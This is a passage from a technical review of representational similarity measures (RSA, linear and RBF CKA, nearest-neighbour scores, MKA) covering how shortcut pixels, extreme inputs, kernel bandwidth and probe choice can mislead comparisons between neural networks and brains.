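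In the second study, Dujmović and colleagues trained one VGG-16 image classifier normally on CIFAR-10 and others on copies of the images with one added pixel, whose position revealed the class. The networks trained with the pixel classified images perfectly when it was present and performed near chance when it was missing, so they had learned to rely on it.

The researchers chose the ten pixel positions to reflect the distances between classes in the normal network. If that network placed cats close to dogs, the pixel for cats would be close to the pixel for dogs. The final positions had a correlation of over 0.90 with these distances. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the distances or when the images had no pixel. The choice of test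 images may have contributed to the high score, because the researchers used the five images per class that were closest to the class average, which would emphasise differences between classes over differences within them.

The third study compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaque monkeys. It used 3,200 images in eight categories and a white 5 × 5 pixel patch. With well-chosen patch positions, a network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as closely as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

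The fourth study tested whether such a coincidence could arise without fitting the positions to any brain data. It used human brain scans and six categories of image, and placed the pixels according to an obvious hierarchy, with those for people and animals close together and those for inanimate objects further away. A network that used only these pixels matched human IT cortex as well as a normally trained one. With random positions, the match was significantly worse. Similar categories often resemble each other in texture, colour and shape, so different features could plausibly produce the same hierarchy in real datasets.

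These studies show that a high RSA score doesn't establish that two systems use the same features. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the studies don't show that published similarities between networks and brains result from such coincidences. They doubt that regression can solve the problem, because researchers don't know which features of natural photographs to regress out. They recommend using a wider range of images and manipulating suspected features experimentally.

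Defenders of RSA can reply that it measures something important even if the features differ. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen argued in 2019 that the distances between activity patterns show what information later stages of processing can use, however that information is spread over neurons. Dujmović and colleagues accept that this is useful, but note that the distances don't show which properties of the images produced them. A stronger reply is Edelman's view that a representation is its pattern of similarities. On this view, two systems with the same pattern have the same representation by definition. But the modulation effect is a problem here too, since two systems' patterns may match on one set of images and not on another.

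In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) defend comparing networks with brains on broader grounds. They argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so systems that solve them should resemble each other. They prove a version of this for networks with no spare neurons. If two such networks solve a hard enough task and their final layers are related by a linear map, their earlier layers must be related too, and even their individual neurons must match. The choice of similarity measure would then matter much less.

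This argument doesn't conflict with the pixel experiments, because finding one pixel is an easy task. Classifying natural photographs may be hard in the relevant sense, or backgrounds and textures may provide easier solutions. Large networks usually have spare neurons, and the theorem assumes agreement at the final layer instead of deriving it from good performance. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect convergence on hard tasks, but it can't show that a particular high score is free of mimicry.

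### A few extreme inputs

A small number of inputs with unusually large activations can largely determine the score. Suppose that 1,000 inputs have centred activation vectors of about length 1 and an effective dimension of 50. The squared entries of the centred kernel matrix then sum to about 1,000²/50 = 20,000. An extra input whose activation vector has length r and is orthogonal to the others adds about r⁴. If r is 12, this input adds about as much as the other 1,000 combined.

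If two otherwise unrelated networks both respond this strongly to the same input, their CKA will be about 0.5, but it will be close to 0 if each has a different extreme input. Debiased CKA largely removes the effect of a single isolated input, because that effect comes mainly from comparing the input with itself. It can't do this for a group of extreme inputs with similar activations. Ten inputs whose activations point in the same direction have as much influence as the single input when each has a length of only about 4.

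Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found such groups in large image classifiers. Very deep or wide networks often have a long run of consecutive layers whose CKA scores with each other are close to 1. These layers can be very different from the corresponding layers in a copy of the network with a different seed, even though the high scores make it look as if many of them do almost nothing.

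The cause was a small share of the images. In the affected layers, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance, and some images had values along it that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images looked alike: in one network they had blue backgrounds, and in a copy with a different seed they had white ones. When the first component accounts for nearly all the variance in both layers, the CKA formula reduces to

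$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx(u_1^\top v_1)^2,$$

where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the layers' first patterns across the inputs. Layers of one network scored close to 1 because they all responded strongly to the same images, and networks with different seeds scored low because they responded strongly to different ones.

To check this, Nguyen and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of images with the largest values. The run of similar layers disappeared in all three networks they tested, and in one, removing 1 per cent was enough. Plain blue images also produced very large activations in the network that responded most strongly to blue backgrounds, while plain white ones did not. The scores came from debiased HSIC estimates, so comparing images with themselves can't explain the effect. Varying the colours of the training images weakened the pattern.

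Researchers can look for extreme inputs by plotting the lengths of the centred activation vectors, and can report the score with and without the longest ones. They can also scale every input's activations to length 1, as Ciernik and colleagues did. This reduces the influence of extreme inputs but may not remove it, because their activation vectors also point in similar directions. But a strong response to blue backgrounds is a real property of the network, so the original score isn't wrong. The score without those images measures how similar the networks are on the rest.

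### Choosing inputs on which models disagree

A researcher can also choose inputs to make a comparison more informative. Suppose we want to know whether a brain region represents the size or the colour of animals. If all the small animals in the photographs are light and all the large ones are dark, networks A and C will match the region equally well. Adding small dark animals and large light ones makes the two networks' patterns of similarity between photographs differ, so they can no longer both match the region perfectly.

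In 2020, Tal Golan and colleagues developed "controversial stimuli", images for which different models make conflicting predictions about human judgements. Dujmović and colleagues recommend them for RSA because they can expose models that match a brain only through a coincidence in the images. Researchers need to choose the images using the models alone, before recording the brain's responses, because choosing them after seeing the brain data can favour one model by chance.

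Finding such images requires a measure of how much models disagree about each one. Another entry in the Re-Align competition, *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection*, reduced the activations of 20 models to their first 16, 32 or 64 principal components. For each image x, it then added up the disagreement between every two models:

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\big(1-\cos(v_i(x),v_j(x))\big).$$

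Here $v_i(x)$ is the reduced activation vector in model i, and $w_{ij}$ is larger when models i and j have a high CKA. Giving similar models more weight is sensible because their disagreement on an image is more surprising than disagreement between models with little in common.

But the formula compares the first component of one model with the first component of another, and principal components have arbitrary signs and their order can differ between models. Two models with the same arrangement of images could therefore appear to disagree. The entry reports almost no correlation between most of the rankings from 16, 32 and 64 components and interprets this as a sign that they captured different aspects of disagreement, but arbitrary axes could produce the same result. Comparing the image's row in one centred kernel matrix with its row in the other avoids the problem, because both rows describe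 how similar the image is to the same set of other images.

Images that produce low CKA among one group of models may not lower it as much among others. The first version of the winning dog entry chose images using 11 models, all of which took images of the same size. Average CKA on the chosen images was 0.416 for those models but 0.453 for the competition's full set. With 25 more varied models, the two averages were 0.441 and 0.446. Researchers who want to compare many models on such images should therefore select the images with a varied group and test them on models not used in the selection. Even then, CKA is low partly because the images were chosen to make it low, so estimating how similar the models usually are requires a separate set of ordinary images.

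## How the kernel changes what counts as similar

The probe set determines which pairs of inputs enter a comparison, and the kernel determines how much each pair counts. With the linear kernel, pairs far from the average input count most, which is why directions with high variance dominate linear CKA. In the four-picture example, the cat-truck pair adds about twice as much to HSIC as the cat-dog pair.

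The RBF kernel gives more weight to near neighbours. With a bandwidth σ, where 2σ² replaces the earlier ℓ, it is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In network A, with σ = 4, the cat has a similarity of 0.88 to the dog, 0.61 to the car and 0.54 to the truck. With σ = 2, these fall to 0.61, 0.14 and 0.08, so most of the cat's remaining similarity is to the dog.

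### Setting the bandwidth

A fixed σ would make the score depend on scale, because doubling all of A's activations has the same effect on its kernel matrix as halving σ. Kornblith and colleagues avoid this by setting σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. The median distance is 4 in A and 6 in B, so a bandwidth of 0.5 means σ = 2 in A and σ = 3 in B. All bandwidths below are multiples of the median distance.

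Researchers apply the rule in different ways. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of how drugs work, uses the median squared distance within each representation, which amounts to a bandwidth of about 1. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) takes one median over the distances from both networks. A shared σ is reasonable if the two networks' activations have similar scales. If one network's activations are ten times larger, σ will be too small for that network or too large for the other.

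### Large bandwidths reproduce linear CKA

Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proved that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{RBF}(\sigma)}=\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{linear}}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The last term means that, at large bandwidths, doubling σ cuts the difference to about a quarter. The main step uses the approximation $e^{-u}\approx 1-u$ for small u. If D is the table of squared distances, each entry of the RBF kernel matrix is roughly

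$$1-\frac{D_{ij}}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves approximately HKH/σ², because HDH = −2HKH for the linear kernel matrix K, as shown in the comparison with RSA. CKA's normalisation then cancels the factor 1/σ².

The result depends on centring. In Alvarez's example, two inputs lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one representation and at (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the other. Without centring, the linear score is 3/√14, or about 0.80, while the RBF score is 1 at every bandwidth.

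The approximation needs $D_{ij}/2\sigma^2$ to be small even for the most distant pair. Alvarez therefore defines the eccentricity of two representations as

$$\rho=\max\!\left(\frac{\text{largest distance in }X}{\text{median distance in }X},\ \frac{\text{largest distance in }Y}{\text{median distance in }Y}\right),$$

and proves that the difference between the two scores is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)², provided σ is at least ρ/2. Here σ is again a multiple of the median. For the four pictures, ρ is 4.47/4 = 1.12, and a bandwidth of 2 already gives almost the same scores as the linear kernel.

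Alvarez tested this on 12 small datasets by comparing hidden layers within simple networks. RBF and linear CKA rarely differed clearly unless the bandwidth was below ρ. On several classification datasets, the scores differed by more than 20 per cent at bandwidths of 0.25 or less, and on one dataset of DNA sequences the difference exceeded 70 per cent in wider networks. On most of the regression datasets, the difference stayed small at every bandwidth, so a bandwidth below ρ doesn't guarantee that the scores will differ much.

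Eccentricity also depends on the single largest distance, so a few unusual inputs can raise it. In one dataset of 2,001 examples, a group of eight moved further from the rest as the networks got wider, and ρ rose from about 15 to 25. More often, ρ falls with width because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to become more equal. For a wide layer without outliers, ρ may be close to 1, and RBF CKA at a bandwidth well above 1 will add almost nothing to linear CKA.

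In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on convolutional networks, linear CKA and RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.8 both identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time. Reducing the RBF bandwidth to 0.2 lowered this to 80.6 per cent. These results help explain why most researchers use the linear kernel.

### Small bandwidths make everything look similar

Shrinking the bandwidth should emphasise near neighbours, but ordinary CKA breaks down if the bandwidth is too small. The table compares the correctly matched pictures with the earlier mistake of swapping the dog and car rows in B:

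| Bandwidth | CKA, matched | CKA, swapped | Debiased CKA, matched | Debiased CKA, swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| linear kernel | 0.991 | 0.348 | 0.990 | −0.179 |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.349 | 0.991 | −0.196 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.355 | 0.993 | −0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.451 | 0.998 | −0.387 |
| 0.2 | 0.978 | 0.963 | 1.000 | −0.500 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.500 |

At a bandwidth of 0.2, the score is high whether or not the rows are matched. It is 0.978 for the matched rows, 0.963 for the swapped rows, and 0.968 on average over all 24 pairings. This happens because each picture has little similarity to any other. The cat's similarity to the dog is only 0.04 in A and 0.25 in B, and its similarity to either vehicle is below 0.00001.

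As the bandwidth approaches zero, both kernel matrices approach the identity matrix I. Reordering the inputs doesn't change I, so it no longer matters which row goes with which. Centring I gives H, and the score becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(HH)}{\lVert H\rVert_F\,\lVert H\rVert_F}=1.$$

Very wide layers push linear CKA towards the same limit, as Gröger and colleagues showed, and a small bandwidth adds to that effect.

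Debiased CKA helps because it leaves out the diagonal. The remaining entries may be tiny, but normalisation removes their overall scale. At a bandwidth of 0.2, the debiased score is 1.000 for the matched pictures and −0.500 for the swapped ones, so the score again depends on the pairing.

Very small bandwidths can give misleading scores even when the diagonal is left out. At a bandwidth of 0.1, two inputs half the median distance apart are about 245 times as similar as two that are 0.6 times the median distance apart. A few near-duplicate photographs could then determine most of the score. Computing debiased CKA at several bandwidths is a useful check, since a result that appears only at the smallest is suspect.

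### Scores based only on neighbours

Another way to focus on nearby inputs is to ignore the rest. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) preferred this approach to CKA in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which argues that different networks are converging on similar representations. They suggested that the exact similarity between a network's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

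Their main measure is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, the average overlap between the two networks' sets of neighbours. Let $N_A(i)$ be the set of the k inputs closest to input i in network A, excluding i itself, and define $N_B(i)$ in the same way. The score is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues also define centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), which is partway between this score and CKA. It uses the centred kernel matrices but adds up products only for neighbours:

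$$S(K,L)=\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_{ij}\,(HKH)_{ij}\,(HLH)_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{S(K,L)}{\sqrt{S(K,K)\,S(L,L)}}.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both of the matrices being compared, and 0 otherwise. S(K, K) compares A's matrix with itself, so it includes all k of each input's nearest neighbours in A. If k is n − 1, every pair of distinct inputs is included and CKNNA becomes CKA without the diagonal. If we replace each product in S(K, L) with 1, the sum is nk times the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score.

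Other papers use the name CKNNA for different formulas. *RL's Razor* (2025) restricts the denominator, as well as the numerator, to neighbours shared by A and B, so unshared neighbours no longer lower the score. If the networks shared a single pair of neighbours among thousands of inputs, this version would be 1 or −1, while the original would usually be close to 0. *ScoreMix* (2025) replaces the fixed number of neighbours with a gradual weighting. CKNNA scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

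The four pictures show how much k can matter:

| Score | Matched | Dog and car swapped in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| CKNNA, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CKNNA, k = 2 | 1 | −1 |

In A, the cat's two nearest neighbours are the dog and then the car. After the swap, B has the same two in the opposite order. The mutual score ignores order within the set, so with k = 2 it misses the mistake. CKNNA detects it because the kernel values have opposite signs, with the cat and dog similar in A but dissimilar in the mislabelled B.

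Neighbour scores also differ from RBF CKA with a small bandwidth. The RBF kernel uses one distance scale for the whole network, so an input in a crowded region can have hundreds of similar inputs while an isolated one has none. A neighbour score gives every input exactly k neighbours, however far away they are. The RBF kernel also depends on the size of the distances, while mutual nearest neighbours depends only on which inputs are closest. The two scores can therefore disagree, as Gröger and colleagues found for vision and language models.

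How local a neighbour score is depends on both k and the number of inputs, so a paper should report both. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* uses k = 5 because a larger k would make the score less local, and Huh and colleagues use k = 10 with about 1,000 inputs. Among 1,000 varied photographs, the ten nearest to a picture of a spaniel might include other breeds and even cats, while among a million they might all be spaniels.

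*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a triplet similarity index that doesn't require choosing k. The index is the share of all triplets of inputs for which the networks agree on whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. If no distances are tied, it averages 1/2 for unrelated representations, whatever the number of inputs or neurons, and it is 1 exactly when the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1 for every k up to n − 2. For the four pictures, the index is 1 when the rows match and 2/3 after the swap.

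The index also limits the influence of extreme inputs. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are outliers, including them changes the index by at most about 0.03, however large their activations are. But when the index is below 1, it mostly measures agreement about distant inputs, not local neighbourhoods. With 1,000 inputs, about 98 per cent of triplets compare two inputs that are both outside the first input's ten nearest neighbours.

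### Kernels that follow a curved surface

Straight-line distance can be misleading if a network's activations lie on a curved surface, or manifold. For example, two points on neighbouring turns of a spiral are close in a straight line but far apart along the spiral. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) proposes manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) for such cases, using a kernel taken from UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

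For each input i, the kernel is zero except for its k nearest neighbours, where it is

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-r_i}{s_i}\right).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance from i to j, and $r_i$ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, which has a similarity of 1. MKA chooses $s_i$ separately for each input so that every row of K has the same sum. An isolated input then has the same total similarity to others as one in a crowded region, which limits the influence of outliers. K isn't symmetric, because in a larger set A's car can be a neighbour of A's truck when the truck isn't a neighbour of the car. MKA centres only the rows, then computes the same normalised agreement as CKA.

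Islam and colleagues compared MKA with RBF CKA at a bandwidth of 1 and at smaller bandwidths. They also tested kCKA, a simpler variant that applies an RBF kernel only to each input's k nearest neighbours.

One test compared 1,000 points sampled along a spiral with matching points along an S-shaped curve. Unrolling either curve gives a line with the points in the same order. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 1 gave this pair a low score, and gave higher scores to distorted versions of the S that no longer formed a line. MKA, kCKA and RBF CKA with a smaller bandwidth all scored the intact pair highest. In another test, five concentric rings of points merged step by step into one, so the score should fall with each step. MKA ordered the steps correctly for every k tested, kCKA did so only for small k, and CKA with a bandwidth of 1 failed.

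These tests favour methods that preserve neighbours, because Islam and colleagues defined the right answer by the shape of the curve or the number of rings. In another test, they moved two clusters of points further apart and expected the score to stay high, since the points still formed two clusters. CKA's score fell. But if the clusters are animals and vehicles, a researcher may well want to know that one network separates them much more than another does.

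On the real networks in *ReSi*, a benchmark of similarity measures, MKA had the best average rank for image classifiers. CKA was clearly best for the language models BERT and ALBERT, and the neighbour-based methods performed about equally well on graph neural networks. These results give some support for trying MKA on image models, but not for replacing CKA everywhere.

MKA also gave different results from CKA on the layers of a ResNet-50 image classifier. With CKA, long runs of layers looked nearly identical, the pattern that Nguyen and colleagues traced to a few images with extreme activations. The pattern was weaker with kCKA and disappeared in the later layers with MKA. Limiting each input's total similarity should have this effect.

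### Choosing a kernel for the question

Linear CKA is a sensible choice for testing whether two networks separate the same broad categories, because large distances should count. If the networks will be used for search, where a user sees only the few closest results, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is more relevant, with k near the number of results shown. CKNNA is suitable when the degree of similarity among those neighbours also matters. RBF CKA is most useful for intermediate distances, at bandwidths below ρ and with the diagonal left out. MKA is worth trying if there is reason to think the activations follow a curve, as they might for images of one object photographed from many angles.

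Reporting a linear score alongside a neighbour score can show differences that either score alone would not. Suppose a probe set has 500 images of animals and 500 of vehicles, and two networks separate the classes equally well but arrange the images within each class in unrelated ways. If the classes are far enough apart, linear CKA will be close to 1, while the mutual neighbour score with k = 10 will be about 10/499, or 0.02.

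The mutual nearest-neighbour score can also be high when linear CKA is low. Suppose two networks place breeds of dog along a line, with 11 photographs of each breed tightly grouped. One orders the breeds by size and the other by coat colour, and the two orders are uncorrelated. Every photograph has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1, while linear CKA is close to 0.

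Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using several measures, and most of the measures ranked the pairs of models similarly. When they compared vision models with language models, the results depended more on the measure. Researchers should choose the kernel, bandwidth and k before seeing the scores, because picking the highest score from many settings inflates the result in the same way as picking the best pair of layers. If they try several settings, they can report the score for each one along with its score for shuffled rows.

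## What a high or low score says about what networks compute

CKA and RSA compare how two layers arrange the same inputs, but researchers often want to know whether two networks do the same thing with those inputs. The two questions are related because later layers can use only the information that reaches them. But two networks can produce the same outputs from different arrangements, or arrange their inputs identically using neurons that play different roles.

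### Agreement between linear decoders

A linear decoder predicts a property of each input, such as whether a picture shows an animal, from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that linear CKA measures how well decoders trained on two networks agree, averaged over many possible properties. This is probably the best reason to connect CKA with what networks compute, since the next layer of a network also starts by taking weighted sums.

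Let z be a list of target values, one for each input, and suppose every neuron has mean zero. The decoder for network A has weights w and output Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

$$\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac b2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the target, and the second penalises large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty. The best weights are $w^*=X^\top z/(nb)$, so the decoder's output is $Xw^*=Kz/(nb)$. The output for network B is $Lz/(nb)$ by the same argument. The dot product of the two outputs is

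$$\frac{z^\top KLz}{n^2b^2}.$$

The average of $zz^\top$ over random targets is the identity matrix if the target values have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs. The average dot product is then $\mathrm{tr}(KL)/(n^2b^2)$. Dividing it by the geometric mean of the same average computed for each network with itself cancels the constants and gives linear CKA.

In the four-picture example, the animal–vehicle target is z = (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives Kz = 16z and Lz = 36z. For the size target, z = (1, −1, 1, −1) and Kz = Lz = 4z. Ordinary regression could reproduce either target exactly from either network. CKA's decoders give a stronger output for the animal–vehicle target because that distinction has more variance in both networks and can be decoded with smaller weights.

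If the penalty applies to the size of the decoder's output instead of its weights, the same derivation gives the average squared CCA correlation. The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends partly on whether information should count for less when decoding it requires large weights. Harvey and colleagues compare the weight penalty to the resources a brain needs to build strong synapses.

The average can be high even when two networks disagree completely about one property. The version of B that shares only the animal–vehicle pattern with A has a CKA of 0.964, but its decoder for size outputs zero for every picture. If a researcher cares about a particular property, it is better to fix the target z and compare the two decoders, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons that test a specific hypothesis. The random targets in the derivation also include many arbitrary labellings that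 no network needs to compute.

The theorem covers only linear decoders, while later layers can combine activations nonlinearly. It also concerns what a decoder could extract, which may include information the network never uses.

Harvey and colleagues also analyse the Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating or reflecting one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. They prove that, with suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between decoder outputs. The average difference can be small while the Procrustes distance is large if the difference between the two kernel matrices is spread over many dimensions, so Procrustes distance is the stricter test.

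### Low scores between networks with the same function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can fall sharply after a change that a linear classifier wouldn't notice. They take a copy of a layer's activations, leave a subset S of the inputs where it is, and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. If S contains a share ρ of the inputs, then as c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

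$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\frac{\lVert m_S\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}.$$

Here x is an input's centred activation vector, $m_S$ is the average of these vectors over S, and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective dimension of the original layer.

Suppose we move the dog and the truck in network A further down the size neuron, away from the cat and the car. The sign of neuron 1 still separates animals from vehicles, and the sign of neuron 2 still separates small things from large ones, so the same two classifiers still work. But CKA falls from 1 to 0.62 when the distance is 4, and approaches 0.24 as the distance grows. The move would not affect the next layer at all if that layer's weights were orthogonal to the direction of the move.

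Davari and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using the last layer before the output and 10,000 training images. They moved all of one class's activations without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier was still over 90 per cent accurate on both the original and the moved activations. Moving one image far enough also lowered the score greatly. In a separate test with two clusters of artificial points, RBF CKA with a bandwidth equal to the median distance fell below 0.2.

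They also trained networks to produce chosen CKA scores while keeping their outputs nearly the same. The original network's accuracy was 85.9 per cent. It was 85.5 per cent after training to maximise linear CKA between all the layers, and 85.4 per cent after training to minimise it. They also made the table of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. In the network with maximised scores, the activations for part of one class had moved far from those for the other images, although the training objective did not specify how the activations should change.

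These networks are contrived, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. But the groups of extreme images that Nguyen and colleagues found in large classifiers had a similar effect without anyone intending it. So a low CKA score is weak evidence that two networks behave differently, especially if removing a few inputs raises the score.

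The order in which a network learns features may also affect its score. Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found in 2024 that feature complexity and learning order bias learned representations. This would affect CKA scores if simple or early features take up most of the variance, even when the network computes the other features equally well.

For example, suppose two networks compute the same two unrelated yes-or-no features, one simple and one complex. The first network represents the simple feature with activations of 3 and −3, and the complex feature with 1 and −1. The second network learned the complex feature first and has these scales reversed. Their CKA is only 0.22, although a linear classifier could read both features perfectly from either network. A and the version of B that shares only A's animal–vehicle pattern have less in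 common, but their CKA is 0.964.

### High scores between networks organised differently

A high score can also be misleading about how networks work. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a training term that pushed each neuron to specialise in a single digit. In the other half, a neuron usually responded to several digits to different degrees.

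They trained 20 networks of each kind and measured how similar they were to the ordinary ones:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how neurons are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last measure treats each neuron as a point whose position depends on its responses to the inputs. It then compares the shapes of the two clouds of points using Gromov–Wasserstein distance, the method described earlier for matching inputs. Only this measure differed significantly between the two kinds of network.

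CKA is invariant to rotation, so its result is unsurprising. But in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, a measure that ignores rotation can miss a real difference in mechanism.

Bertram and colleagues also found that, in the specialised networks, different digits relied on more separate sets of neurons, and neurons that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected. The differences in behaviour were small. The specialised networks averaged 28.2 per cent accuracy on heavily blurred images, compared with 31.8 per cent for the ordinary networks, and the difference wasn't significant at any single level of blur. The training term also changed how sharply neurons responded and how they were connected, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the neurons' overall organisation.

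Recordings from mice gave a clearer example of a functional difference that CKA and RSA can miss. Bertram and colleagues compared whole populations of neurons with subsets of about 100, chosen either from across the population or from a few groups of neurons with similar responses. Nearly all the CKA and RSA scores were close to their maximum for both kinds of subset. In one set of recordings from the visual cortex, however, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the stimulus with 80 per cent accuracy using neurons from across the population, but only 20 per cent using neurons from a few groups.

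CKA can also miss the effects of training. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with one that had memorised random labels and one with random weights. CKA was fairly high in the early layers, even though the filters looked completely different. Similarities between the input images' pixels probably explain much of the high CKA.

### Tests against known differences

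These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. Ding and colleagues, whose experiment on deleting BERT's components was described earlier, were the first to test whether similarity measures track differences in the accuracy of classifiers trained on the representations. Later benchmarks extended this approach to more networks and more kinds of difference.

*ReSi* applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can group networks by one aspect of their training: the share of random labels, the amount of distortion, or the degree to which artificial "shortcut" features reveal the label. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity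 scores.

The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on photographs and for BERT on film reviews, using the CLS token. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations, and the others are scores for separating the groups, where 1 is perfect:

| Test | CKA, ResNet-18 | RSA, ResNet-18 | CKA, BERT | RSA, BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in accuracy | 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
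| Difference in predicted probabilities | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Random labels | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Distortion | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Distance between layers | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The shortcut test comes closest to testing mechanism, because the networks may reach the right answer using different features. CKA and RSA separated the ResNet-18 groups perfectly but did badly on BERT. The probe set contained random shortcuts, so networks that relied on them had to arrange the inputs differently from networks that didn't. Dujmović and colleagues found high RSA scores between networks that used different features, but they chose the shortcuts in their images to produce that result. A similarity score can therefore reveal a difference in features when the probe set separates those features.

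No measure did best everywhere. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for graph networks. Jaccard similarity, which compares the nearest neighbours of each input, ranked first for vision. The networks in the first two tests differed only in their seed, which probably helps explain the weak correlations. *ReSi* uses only the last hidden layer, so its rankings may not apply to earlier layers.

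Correlations with behaviour were higher in a study of more varied networks. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and measured how similarly the classifiers behaved, including whether they made mistakes on the same images. They then correlated these behavioural similarities with several representational scores:

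| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The decoding interpretation helps explain why CKA does well here, because the "behaviour" comes from linear classifiers applied to the same activations. The result may not hold for behaviour that depends on more complex processing. The models also included untrained versions of four architectures, which both CKA and behaviour easily distinguish from trained networks, so some of the correlation may come from that difference alone. Even so, the low scores for regression and CCA suggest that more flexible ways of matching networks can hide differences that affect their predictions.

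Bo and colleagues don't think a good measure has to match behaviour exactly. Large networks can produce similar outputs in different ways, so a representational score that doesn't match behaviour may reflect a real internal difference.

### Choosing between models with RSA

Neuroscientists and psychologists also use RSA to decide which of several models best explains a set of responses. The alternative is usually regression, which predicts the responses directly from each model's features. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Representational Similarity Analysis Reliable?*, initially concluded that regression was better at this regardless of sample size or noise. But they had simulated the responses with a linear regression model, which gives regression an advantage.

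Their broader simulations gave mixed results. Each used a true model with ten relevant features and a rival in which some of those features had been replaced. With 200 stimuli and five replaced features, the methods chose the true model this often:

| How the responses arose | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly from the features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
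| From the arrangement of the stimuli, with a linear readout | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| From the arrangement of the stimuli, with a curved readout | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

These RSA results are based on correlation distance. With Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation instead, RSA was 83.4 per cent accurate in the last condition, well below regression.

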